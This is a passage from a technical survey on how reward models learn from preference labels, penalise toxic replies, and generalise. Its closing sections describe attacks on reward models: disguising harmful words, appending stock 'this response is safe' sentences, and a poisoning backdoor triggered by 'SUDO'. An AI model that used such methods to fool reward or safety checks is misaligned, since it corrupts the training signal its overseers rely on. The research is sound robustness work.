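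A second label can correct the first error and cause another. Suppose an annotator prefers the short correct reply to the long useless one. The margin is −0.2, the push is 0.55, and the features differ by (0, 1, −2.8). The same learning rate gives weights of about (−0.5, 1.05, −1.29). The useless reply drops to −3.87, but a correct reply of length 2 scores −1.53, below reply B's new score of −0.89. Real training avoids such swings by taking tiny steps and averaging over many pairs. Wang and colleagues used learning rates of one to three millionths and batches of 128.

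Sun and colleagues point out that when the features are fixed, this procedure is logistic regression on the differences between two sets of features. The scalar head of a full-sized reward model learns in the same way, with the entries of the hidden state as its features. Training also updates the rest of the network, so it can change these features.

### Why some mistakes get little correction

In the example, the second label's push was only slightly larger than the first's, but it changed the weights about twice as much because its two replies differed more, mainly in length. Xie and colleagues show the same effect in real reward models. The change to the scalar head equals the push times the distance between the two hidden states. For the rest of the network, this distance sets an upper limit on the change if the hidden state responds smoothly to changes in the weights. They also found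 that, among pairs with nearly the same push, the gradient still grew with distance.

A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request have little in common, so their hidden states are far apart. Two versions of a program that differ by one logical error have almost the same hidden state. In RewardBench, Xie and colleagues found the smallest distances and weakest gradients among the reasoning pairs, which include code, while safety and chat pairs were much further apart. Reply B would therefore produce a strong correction, and a polite reply that places an error on line 4 when it is on line 3 would produce a weak one, even if the network were equally wrong about both. On this account, a reward model trained with the standard loss learns to penalise an insult more easily than a subtly unhelpful answer.

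Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between the pair's hidden states, relative to a running average. They tested it on all four combinations of two base models and two datasets. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four. Accuracy on safety pairs rose by 2.5 points in one, fell by about 1 in another, and barely changed in the other two.

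This remedy gives more weight to pairs of similar replies, while Lin and colleagues' filter removes pairs with similar scores. The two can conflict, since similar replies often get similar scores. Which is better probably depends on how reliable the labels are. Xie and colleagues assume well-curated data, in which two near-identical replies usually differ by one decisive mistake. In HH-RLHF, many labels on close pairs are little better than guesses, so giving those pairs more weight would also amplify the noise.

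### A low score has no fixed meaning

If a reward model scores A at 1.8 and B at −2.5, it predicts that about 99% of people would prefer A. Scores of 101.8 and 97.5 would give exactly the same prediction and loss. The loss also stays the same if the network adds 100 to the scores of both replies to one prompt and subtracts 50 from the scores of both replies to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves this using the fact that the probability of the labels depends only on score differences within a prompt. The constant b in the scalar head's formula cancels out of every score difference, so this loss never adjusts it.

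The scores therefore have no zero point that separates good replies from bad ones. Wang and colleagues' best reward model gave the replies in RewardBench scores between −33.5 and 2.65. A reply that scored −15 was equally likely to be the chosen one or the rejected one, so that score might belong to an insult or to the best available answer to a hard question.

Adding a constant to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change which of sixteen replies scores highest. But if the constant differs between prompts, deleting every reply in a dataset that scores below some threshold may be strict for one prompt and lenient for another. Wang and colleagues say that Bradley–Terry models can filter data only by relative score, such as keeping the top reply of ten. Reinforcement learning can avoid the problem by comparing replies to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues sampled four replies at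 a time and compared each one's score with the average of the other three, which cancels the constant.

Scores for different prompts are still somewhat related, because the same network produces them all. Bai and colleagues scored replies from a separate collection of chatbot conversations and found that those marked as harmful scored significantly lower than the others, even though the replies answered different prompts. The loss does not guarantee this pattern, so developers have to check for it before relying on it.

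Annotators could also compare replies to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that this would make labels more accurate, because the replies would differ more in quality. In their experiments, these comparisons produced better reward models, especially when the replies to each prompt were similar. They would also put all prompts on one scale, though that scale would still have no natural zero. But the annotator in these experiments was another reward model, which can score any text. People might find it much harder to compare a correct bug fix with a good poem.

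### Ratings, strengths and plain classification

Asking annotators to rate each reply on a fixed scale would supply the missing zero point. A reward model can learn such ratings by regression, minimising the squared difference between its score and the annotators' rating. A fair comparison of the two methods requires both kinds of label on the same replies, which Wang and colleagues collected. Annotators rated each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4, then chose the better of two replies and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs. After removing outliers and pairs on which people disagreed, the researchers had 7,118 pairs.

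Ratings and comparisons capture somewhat different information. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. On RewardBench, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the ratings scored 93.0, and one trained on plain comparisons scored 91.5.

Some of that gap came from discarding the strength of each preference. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using it. The first, introduced for Llama 2, subtracts the strength (1, 2 or 3) from the difference between the two replies' scores inside the loss, so a "much better" reply has to outscore the other by more. This method scored 91.5, the same as plain comparisons. The second multiplies the loss by the strength, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. It scored 92.7, close to the result from ratings.

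Their explanation is that subtraction penalises correct rankings. If the annotators call A much better than B and the network already scores A higher by 1, the subtracting loss is still 2.13, while the multiplying loss is 0.94. If the network instead scores A lower by 3, the subtracting loss is 6.00 and the multiplying loss is 9.15. Multiplying may also reduce the effect of annotation errors, which are more common among slight preferences.

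Training on ratings first and then on strength-weighted comparisons gave the best score, 93.7, while the reverse order gave 92.2. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why the methods complement each other: reducing the squared error on individual scores also lowers an upper limit on the error in pairwise predictions. Differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues used RewardBench itself to choose which version of each model to report.

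Preference strengths help only if annotators report them reliably. Xie and colleagues tried both strength-based losses on a larger and more varied collection of feedback, and neither consistently beat the plain loss. They suspect that the models overfitted to noisy strengths. Ratings can be noisy too, because people do not always rate the same exchange the same way. But a model trained on ratings produces scores that can be interpreted without comparing replies. In Wang and colleagues' data, 0 means an unhelpful reply and 4 means a perfectly helpful one, so a developer can filter with a fixed threshold. Lambert reports that almost everyone still trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps ratings as supplementary information.

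Sun and colleagues question whether training needs pairs, since choosing the best reply requires only the right order, not accurate probabilities. They split each pair and train an ordinary classifier to predict, for each reply separately, whether it was chosen or rejected. The classifier's output before conversion to a probability serves as the score, and reflects how often a reply would win against the typical alternatives. The drawback is that a label no longer shows which reply it was compared with. The vague reply "Programs can fail for many reasons" is labelled chosen when paired with reply B and rejected when paired with reply A.

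One study compared the methods in over 12,000 runs, using prompts from HH-RLHF and judging each reward model by the reply it picked as best out of 500. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less when labels were noisy, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Annotators disagree often enough that this may favour classification for most human data, though the result may not hold for a large network trained in full on human choices. In the study, another reward model supplied the labels, with errors added by formula, and the models under test were small ones that worked from fixed numerical summaries of the text.

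### Whether the probabilities are right

A reward model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often people prefer each reply. For example, among pairs with a score difference of 1, people should prefer the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, because doubling every score would leave the ranking and therefore the accuracy unchanged but make the predicted probabilities more extreme.

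Bai and colleagues grouped held-out pairs by score difference and checked how often annotators had chosen the higher-scoring reply. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident: annotators chose the higher-scoring reply somewhat more often than the scores implied. For text like the training data, score differences therefore corresponded to how consistently people chose one reply over the other, as the formula for the best margin predicts.

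The match was worse for good replies. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs where both replies scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest that good replies are harder to tell apart, that the dataset contains few of them, and that their scores are close together. This matters for training a policy, because training pushes it towards high-scoring replies, where the scores are least reliable.

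In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested more recent reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model scores four replies and only one is correct. They converted the scores into probabilities by extending the Bradley–Terry rule to more than two options. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic replies, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance come in degrees, so a model's confidence can follow them, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong. Their test compares a model's confidence with a benchmark's correct answers, while Bai and colleagues' test compares it with how a group of people voted.

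## What inside the network lowers the score of a toxic reply

An insult can lower a reward model's score only by changing the hidden state in a way that reduces the scalar head's weighted sum. The usual explanation is that the language model already has features for insult, hostility and danger when preference training begins, because they help it predict text. Representing hostility, for example, helps it predict the next line of an angry forum thread. Preference training then mostly sets how much each feature raises or lowers the score.

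Researchers have found features in reward models that respond to offensive or dangerous text, and have changed scores by altering individual features. They have also shown that reward models trained on identical data score words differently if they start from different language models. The rest of this account is inference, namely that features for insults exist before preference training and that training changes the weights on those features far more than the features themselves. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, claim more generally that most features come from pretraining, and label this an "unsubstantiated hypothesis".

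### How a feature changes the score

A feature corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across its thousands of entries. If a feature is present with strength z, it adds z times its direction d to the hidden state. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, shows that the score is then approximately a sum with one term for each feature:

r ≈ z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + … + constant

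Here w is the scalar head's list of weights, and w · d is the feature's effective weight. A feature with a negative effective weight lowers the score whenever it is present, and a stronger feature lowers it more.

Suppose the insult in reply B activates an insult feature with strength 3 and effective weight −0.9, which contributes −2.7 to the score. Reply A activates a "names a specific fix" feature with strength 2 and effective weight 0.8, which contributes 1.6. If everything else contributes 0.2 to each reply, A scores 1.8 and B scores −2.5. (These figures are invented to match the scores in the opening example.) Of the 4.3-point margin, 2.7 points come from the insult and 1.6 from the missing fix. A polite reply with no fix would score 0.2, so the network can penalise an unhelpful reply without any feature for unhelpfulness, because the reply lacks features that raise the score.

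### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Reading the hidden state one entry at a time doesn't reveal its features. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, describe the cause, known as superposition: a network can represent more features than it has entries by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Each entry then takes part in many features. To pull these features apart, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to compare replies:

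1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record the hidden states at one layer.
2. An encoder turns each hidden state h into a much longer list of feature strengths, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero: z = TopK(W_enc(h − c)).
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the hidden state: ĥ = W_dec z + c.
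4. Training adjusts both parts, and the offset c, to make the squared difference between h and ĥ as small as possible.

Because only K features can be active at once, the autoencoder does best by learning directions that recur across many texts. No one specifies these directions in advance. To name a feature, researchers collect passages that activate it and ask a language model what the passages have in common, so the name is a guess based on examples.

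### A reward model built from named features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built SARM, a reward model whose score is an exact sum of feature contributions. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using 50 million sequences of general web text and no preference labels. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. They then discarded the language model's upper layers, froze the encoder and attached a scalar head to its output. They trained the head and the lower layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

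OpenAI's GPT-4o then described the features. Four of them received these weights:

| GPT-4o's description | Weight in the scalar head |
|---|---|
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 |
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 |

The sign of each weight matters more than its size, because a feature's contribution also depends on how strongly the feature activates. Training only on preference pairs gave both harmful features negative weights. In SARM, reply B would probably lose points through the first feature, and reply A would gain some through the third.

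The features match their descriptions only loosely. One passage that activated the "derogatory and offensive" feature is a joke in which a bartender calls his customers "a bunch of sausages". Another advises the reader to keep a low profile and use aliases, which is neither derogatory nor offensive. A separate profanity feature activated on a passage with a foul-mouthed robot, but also on the sentence "I made a decision to stop cussing." A reward model that gave this feature a negative weight would lower the scores of replies that only discuss swearing, as well as those that contain it.

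Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of changing a weight. They used a separate set of safety pairs to find the feature most strongly associated with safe replies, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the replies in RewardBench 2. Scores rose clearly for the correct replies to safety prompts but stayed largely the same for all other replies, including unsafe replies to the same prompts. The margin between safe and unsafe replies therefore grew.

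This is a real intervention, but its design guarantees part of the result. SARM's score is a weighted sum, so changing one feature's weight can only affect the scores of replies in which that feature is active. The experiment does show that this feature is active mainly in safe replies. However, it raised a reward for safety and left the penalty on the "derogatory and offensive" feature unchanged. Weakening that penalty and rescoring insults would be a more direct test.

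When Zhang and colleagues replaced SARM's trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 73.6 to 68.4, but its safety score fell only from 91.3 to 88.9. The autoencoder's features help, but the model could make most of its safety judgements without them, presumably because the layers below already carry the necessary information. Those layers came from the pretrained Llama but kept changing during preference training. Freezing the encoder therefore did not fully freeze the features, and the "derogatory and offensive" feature may respond to different text after that training than it did before.

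### Features in ordinary reward models

Unlike an ordinary reward model, SARM computes its score from readable features. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained ordinary reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then fitted sparse autoencoders to them. For each of 16,384 features, they compared its total strength in chosen and rejected replies. GPT-4o rated the features that differed most as much more relevant to safety than randomly picked ones. People who rated 500 features gave the same rating as GPT-4o for over 80% of them.

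GPT-4o describes the top-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its contrast score is 0.59, and under the researchers' formula a positive score means the feature was stronger in the chosen replies. This is surprising if the feature detects harmful replies, but it may instead respond to harmful subjects, which a good refusal also mentions. This kind of comparison shows that a feature correlates with people's choices but doesn't show whether the reward model uses the feature to compute its score.

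Riggs and Brinkmann tested how individual features affect a reward model's score by deleting them. The model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on HH-RLHF. They fitted autoencoders with some 32,000 features each to six of its layers, and used a fast approximation to pick the 300 features likely to affect the score most. They then deleted these one at a time and rescored the replies. Deleting a feature for "I don't know" raised the score of one chosen reply from 4.79 to 6.02 but didn't change the rejected reply's score, because the feature wasn't active there. This is causal evidence that the model penalises a kind of unhelpful reply through a particular feature.

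The labels are a likely reason for this penalty. A commenter on the study counted the HH-RLHF training pairs in which only one reply contained "I don't know". The phrase was in the rejected reply in 230 pairs and in the chosen reply in 165. By the formula for the best margin, this fairly weak tendency would justify a penalty of about 0.33 if the replies did not differ in any other way. That figure is not directly comparable to the 1.2-point effect, which came from a reply picked because the feature mattered a lot there.

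The deleted features usually accounted for only part of a score difference. When the prompt asked for the capital of France, the model scored "I don't know" at −7.19, lower than an irrelevant joke, and part of the gap came from missing punctuation. Riggs and Brinkmann also looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, and none of the features they examined in detail was for insults. Several were crude, such as one that lowered the score when a reply contained a web address. One of the researchers suggested that the model was weak and would not be typical of newer ones.

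Nadaf's results show why it is useful to delete or swap parts of a network. Each layer of a language model has two components, an attention step that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward step that processes each token separately. The hidden state is the sum of these components' outputs, so the score can be split into one contribution per component. In two widely used 8-billion-parameter reward models, the final feed-forward step was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs, including safety pairs. This might suggest that the penalty for harm arises at the end of the network.

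To test whether these contributions predict effects, Nadaf replaced a component's output on the chosen reply with its output on the rejected reply and measured how much the score changed. Across the 64 components, the size of a component's contribution did not predict how much the score changed. For the safety pair, the rank correlation was −0.07 in one model and 0.08 in the other. In a helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward step contributed 5.6 points, but swapping its output had almost no effect, while swapping the output of the first feed-forward step changed the score by 30.3 points. Nadaf's explanation is that parallel routes in the network can make up for a missing late component, but nothing downstream can replace an early one.

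The test used only one pair for each quality in each model, so the exact correlations mean little. A large effect in the first layer doesn't show that the network recognises insults there. The hidden state at that layer holds little beyond the words themselves, so swapping it is close to swapping the text. Nadaf recommends using contributions to find candidates and interventions to support any causal claim.

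### How safety labels changed the scores

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two trained reward models, whereas the methods described so far look inside only one. Both models came from the OpenAssistant project and had 435 million parameters. One was trained on three datasets about answering questions, summarising and following instructions. The other was trained on those three and HH-RLHF, so any difference between the models should come mainly from the helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

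Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs for 19 properties, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a regression to each model's scores:

score = prompt effect + β₁ × property₁ + β₂ × property₂ + … + error

The prompt effect accounts for whatever the two replies to a prompt share. Each β estimates how many points a property adds to the score when the other properties stay the same. The regression uses only the score and these properties, which are labels on the text, so it cannot identify which features in the network produce the effect.

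For harmlessness, β was −0.85 in the model without HH-RLHF and 2.09 in the model with it. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry rule, the first model would give a harmless reply a 30% chance of beating an otherwise similar harmful one, and the second would give it an 89% chance. The β for eloquence was lower in the second model, at 0.81 compared with 1.40. The second model also penalised sexually explicit content and breaches of privacy more heavily.

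The change of sign fits the idea that training sets how the score depends on harm. The first model could already distinguish harmful from harmless text to some degree, or detect something correlated with harm, but it gave harmful text higher scores. Its training data may have rewarded full answers, and a full answer to a dangerous question is harmful. However, this model had already been trained on other preference data, so its scores don't show what a purely pretrained network represents.

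Revel and colleagues also checked how often each model gave the chosen reply the higher score. Agreement rose from 57% of pairs to 74%. That net gain hides some losses, because 8% of pairs went from right to wrong:

| Model without HH-RLHF | Model with HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
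| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

The last column leaves out the 73% of pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo's marks favoured neither reply. Where the second model disagreed with the annotator, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. Some of the model's apparent errors are therefore probably due to doubtful labels, such as a "chosen" reply that is more harmful than the rejected one. But two language models could also share a mistake, and the researchers found that some of the 19 marks changed when a different language model did the marking.

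The 19 properties won't capture many of the differences between harmless and harmful replies, so neither coefficient proves that harmlessness itself changes the score. To test cause more directly, the researchers had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning, and analysed those whose marks for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Among the properties they tested, only changes in positivity had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would start ranking a pair wrongly rose by 13% when the chosen reply became less positive and by 12% when the rejected reply became more positive, so a more cheerful tone can recover a little of the score that a harmful reply loses.

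### Scoring every one-word reply

If the reply is a single token, researchers can test every possible reply. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A vocabulary holds about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. Only the token changes between replies, so it must cause any difference in score.

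A 2-billion-parameter model built on Gemma gave its lowest scores to slurs, profanity and words for violence, as expected from harmlessness training. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, built on Llama, gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code such as ".assertFalse". Code is a useless answer to the question, so this looks more like a penalty for unhelpfulness. Both models perform well on RewardBench, so models with similar accuracy can penalise quite different outputs.

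Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear too often in rejected or unsafe training examples. That would fit what Chehbouni and colleagues found in HH-RLHF, where "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-team prompts than in the helpfulness prompts. If that is the cause, the network has learned to penalise words for the groups that people abuse as well as the abuse itself. The token experiment shows that the words lower the score, but the link to training data is still a hypothesis.

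The penalties depend on the question. When the researchers asked for the "worst thing ever" instead, words with negative meanings scored higher than positive ones. A reward model can therefore accept a word as a fitting answer to one prompt and mark it down in another, which a list of forbidden words could not do. The scores also spread out more among positive words when the question asked for the best thing. Christian and colleagues worry that asking annotators for the better reply, and never for the worse one, may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad replies. (HH-RLHF's red-team task did ask for the worse one.)

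Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and in many of the models this held even after the researchers accounted for positive and negative meaning. A language model learns how common words are in pretraining, but a word's frequency doesn't indicate whether it is a good answer. The higher scores for common words were one sign that the starting model influences the score in unintended ways.

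### What the starting model contributes

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested that influence. They used word lists from psychology to compare words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", with words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". They tried 54 versions of the question. When it asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked relationship words higher. The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words, both before and after instruction tuning, which turns a raw language model into an assistant.

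These ten reward models came from different developers, so the researchers trained their own. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and used the same preference pairs and training settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the first checkpoint, then narrowed until it levelled off about a third of the way through training, and it never closed with about 77,000 pairs. In other runs, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. Models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point.

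Because the data and settings were identical, this is good evidence that the starting model causes part of the difference in scores. It also complicates the view that pretraining provides neutral features whose weights depend on people's choices. The scalar head is not biased towards love over freedom when training begins, so something in the network must make some scores easier to learn than others. Christian and colleagues say that explaining how this happens will require tools for examining the network's internals. They tested broad values, not insults, so their results support the inherited-feature account of toxicity only by analogy.

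Many reward models start from instruction-tuned models, so their abilities before preference training don't all come from pretraining. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), every reward model that started from a further-trained version of Llama 8B outperformed the one that started from the raw base model, and the best started from Meta's Instruct version. Abilities gained in that extra training seemed to carry over. Developers usually train instruction-tuned models to refuse dangerous requests and stay polite, so a reward model built on one may inherit a clearer distinction between civil and abusive replies than the raw language model had. None of these studies followed a single insult feature from the raw language model through instruction tuning to the finished reward model, so they don't show how much each stage contributes.

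## How far the penalty reaches beyond the training examples

A policy will write insults and dangerous advice that no annotator labelled, so a reward model's penalty has to carry over to new text. How well it carries over depends on how the new text differs from the training data. A new preference pair may come from the same annotators and language models as the training data, involve a subject or kind of harm that the training data lacked, or reword a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly in a way that should not change the ranking. A reward model that does well on one of these kinds of pair may still do poorly on the others.

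### New pairs from the same source

The mildest test uses preference pairs that developers held back from training. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with the annotator on 74% of held-out pairs from their base set, 70% from the batch that used best-of-N sampling, and 67% of those written by policies trained with reinforcement learning. The replies improved from batch to batch, which made the better one in each pair harder to pick out. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 42,537 pairs from HH-RLHF, and it ranked 63.3% of 512 held-out pairs correctly.

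Reward models fall short of full agreement with held-out labels partly because people disagree about which reply is better. If 70% of people would choose reply A over reply B, a model that always picks A will agree with a randomly chosen annotator 70% of the time, and no model can do better on that pair. Researchers can't tell from held-out labels alone whether the model or the annotator misjudged a pair, so they also build tests whose correct answers they decide in advance.

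Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic researchers had assembled earlier. It chose the right reply 86% of the time, while people averaged 75%. The model was strikingly confident in three of its errors. In each, the better reply admitted ignorance and the worse one gave a polished explanation that was subtly wrong. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the model strongly preferred a long explanation of the Electoral College to a reply that apologised for not knowing and suggested Google. The explanation put the total number of electors at 270 and the votes needed to win at 250, but the correct figures are 538 and 270.

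Bai and colleagues point out that a person wrote the misleading reply, whereas the reward model had trained only on text from language models. The labels may also explain the error, because nobody expected the annotators to check facts thoroughly. Riggs and Brinkmann found that a reward model trained on the same data had an "I don't know" feature that lowered scores. The penalty for unhelpful replies had carried over to new text, as it should, but it lowered the score of an honest reply that should have beaten the misleading one.

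### From pairs to best-of-four

*RewardBench* (2024) turned this kind of test into a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected reply, covering chat, reasoning and safety. The safety prompts include requests a model should refuse and others it should answer. As reward models improved, the benchmark became a poor guide to their usefulness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

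*RewardBench 2*, the successor to *RewardBench*, uses new prompts written by people, whereas most benchmarks reuse prompts from tests of language models. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it contains 1,865 cases in six parts: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. In every part except ties, the reward model must score the one correct reply above three wrong ones.

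This format is stricter than a choice between two replies. Suppose a model ranks the correct reply above each of three wrong ones 90% of the time. It gets 90% of cases right if its mistakes all fall on the same prompts, but only 70% if no two mistakes fall on the same prompt. Models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one, and *RewardBench 2* reports that scores on the new benchmark correlate highly with performance in later use.

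Safety is one of the easier categories for a strong reward model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) tested two open reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, each with about 8 billion parameters. Their developers trained them on 26 million curated preference pairs, about 160 times as many as HH-RLHF contains. The version built on Llama 3.1 scored 96.3% on safety but 65.3% on precise instruction following. The Qwen3 version scored 94.0% and 49.4%.

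Differences of a few points between papers mean little. Puri and Prakash give the Llama-based model an overall score of 83.8, while *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives the same model 87.0.

### What a high safety score shows

A reward model could do well on safety cases by recognising danger or by favouring the usual wording of a refusal. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) examined how well wording predicts the correct answers in RewardBench 2. A language model proposed simple yes-or-no checks, such as whether a reply contains "sorry", and wrote each as a line of code. The researchers ran the checks on one part of the data and kept those that were still linked to the correct answer in another part.

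In the safety cases, 61 checks survived. 89% of replies with apologetic words were correct, compared with about 25% of all replies. When the prompt concerned personal information and the reply contained a refusal phrase, the reply was always correct. Replies containing numbers were slightly more likely to be wrong, at 82% compared with about 75% of all replies.

Ravuru and Srivastava's figures don't show that a program searching for "sorry" could match a trained reward model, because they do not say how many correct replies contain an apology. If half of them don't, the program would have to guess on those. The researchers also didn't test a reward model on these patterns, and a model need not use every pattern in its data. In another experiment, they found words that strongly predicted whether a film review was favourable. When they edited 13 of these patterns out of reviews, none of the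 edits significantly changed the output of a classifier trained on such reviews.

The right reply to a dangerous request is often a refusal, just as a favourable review is usually full of praise, so refusal wording isn't an accident of the benchmark either. The safety score doesn't show whether a reward model would also favour "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as a reply to the question about the missing colon. Testing that requires prompts that deserve an answer, which over-refusal tests supply.

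### Changing the words of a known pair

Rewording tests hold the prompt fixed and alter the replies, so the researcher knows what changed. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) used these tests in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* to find out why a reward model prefers one reply to another. They listed 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity and politeness. For each one, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words in a reply and rewrote the text around them, making the preferred reply worse or the other one better. If the reward model's preference then flipped, that attribute had affected it.

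Two reward models can score the same reply higher for different reasons. Jiang and colleagues compared two 0.4-billion-parameter reward models with the same architecture, only one of which had been trained on harmlessness comparisons. In one pair, the better reply declined to reveal private information about a phone number. Both models scored it higher, so an accuracy test would count both as correct. The model without harmlessness training reversed its ranking when the reply was rewritten to be less polite, less relevant or less assertive. The other model kept its ranking after all of those changes and reversed it only when the rewrite affected private information or made the reply less informative. Across many pairs, the harmlessness-trained model was also more sensitive to harmful content, which fits the regression results of Revel and colleagues.

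Some rewrites showed that the penalty for rudeness is unreliable. Replies in HH-RLHF often deflect a harmful question with something like "What do you mean?" Jiang and colleagues collected 110 comparisons between such a reply and a version with "the hell" added. A reward model that reliably penalised disrespect would never score the ruder version higher.

| Reward model | Parameters | Ruder version scored higher |
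|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant Pythia | 1.4 billion | 75% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, without harmlessness data | 0.4 billion | 51% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, with harmlessness data | 0.4 billion | 56% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias | 8 billion | 30% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (v0.2) | 8 billion | 15% |

Harmlessness training made no clear difference here, although it had made the model more sensitive to harmful content. A likely reason is that abuse and harmful content tend to appear in the same replies, so the training data contains few rude refusals that could teach a model to penalise rudeness alone. The larger models did much better, but even the Skywork model, then the best on RewardBench under 10 billion parameters, scored the ruder version higher about one time in seven. The test covers a single mild phrase and models from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would fail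 to penalise a real insult.

### Searching for failures

Jiang and colleagues had to decide beforehand which attributes might matter, whereas Pathmanathan and Huang used the reward model's own scores to search for replies it misjudged. To find good replies with unfairly low scores, they started with a language model trained to write the preferred kind of reply. At each step, they took its most likely next tokens and chose the one that the reward model scored lowest, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. The reply should still be good, because every token came from a model trained to write preferred replies. To find bad replies with high scores, they trained a language model on reversed labels and chose the highest-scoring token at each step. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 then judged whether each reply was good or bad.

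Pathmanathan and Huang compared this guided search with random rewrites and with the attribute method. All three found bad replies that scored too high, but only the guided search worked well for finding good replies that scored too low, probably because these errors depend on quirks of the particular reward model that nobody would think to list.

They then added about 4,250 of the failures, correctly labelled, to the HH-RLHF training pairs and trained a new reward model. To test it, they had a language model disguise the replies in held-out pairs by padding them, putting harmful keywords in capitals, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. A person still recognises a misspelled insult, but the misspelling breaks into different tokens, so a reward model that relies on the usual ones may miss it. On average, the disguises reduced the new model's accuracy less than the original's,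 though capital letters were an exception. Accuracy on undisguised pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7%, and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset. Each test used 512 pairs, so drops that small could be due to chance.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* attacks pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly. One method computes which words most affect each reply's score, has GPT-4o rephrase them without changing the meaning, and repeats this until the ranking flips. After this rephrasing of the HH-RLHF pair about getting drunk to feel better, the reward model scores the reply that welcomes the drinking higher than the one that suggests other ways to calm down.

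A second method adds a stock sentence to each reply. The correct reply gets "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading", and the wrong one gets "This response is helpful and safe for general users". These additions made a reward model prefer the wrong date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. The third method requires tampering during training. When 10% of a reward model's training data was poisoned, inserting the word "SUDO" into the prompt reversed its preference.

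The study's results table lists 0% accuracy on altered pairs before any repair because the researchers kept only the alterations that succeeded. The figure therefore doesn't show how often attempted alterations succeed. Some alterations change the merits of the reply. The rephrased advice about alcohol opens with "Wow" and calls drinking the user's "go-to", which makes it more flippant than the original. A reply that warns that it may be misleading also gives people a reason to trust it less.

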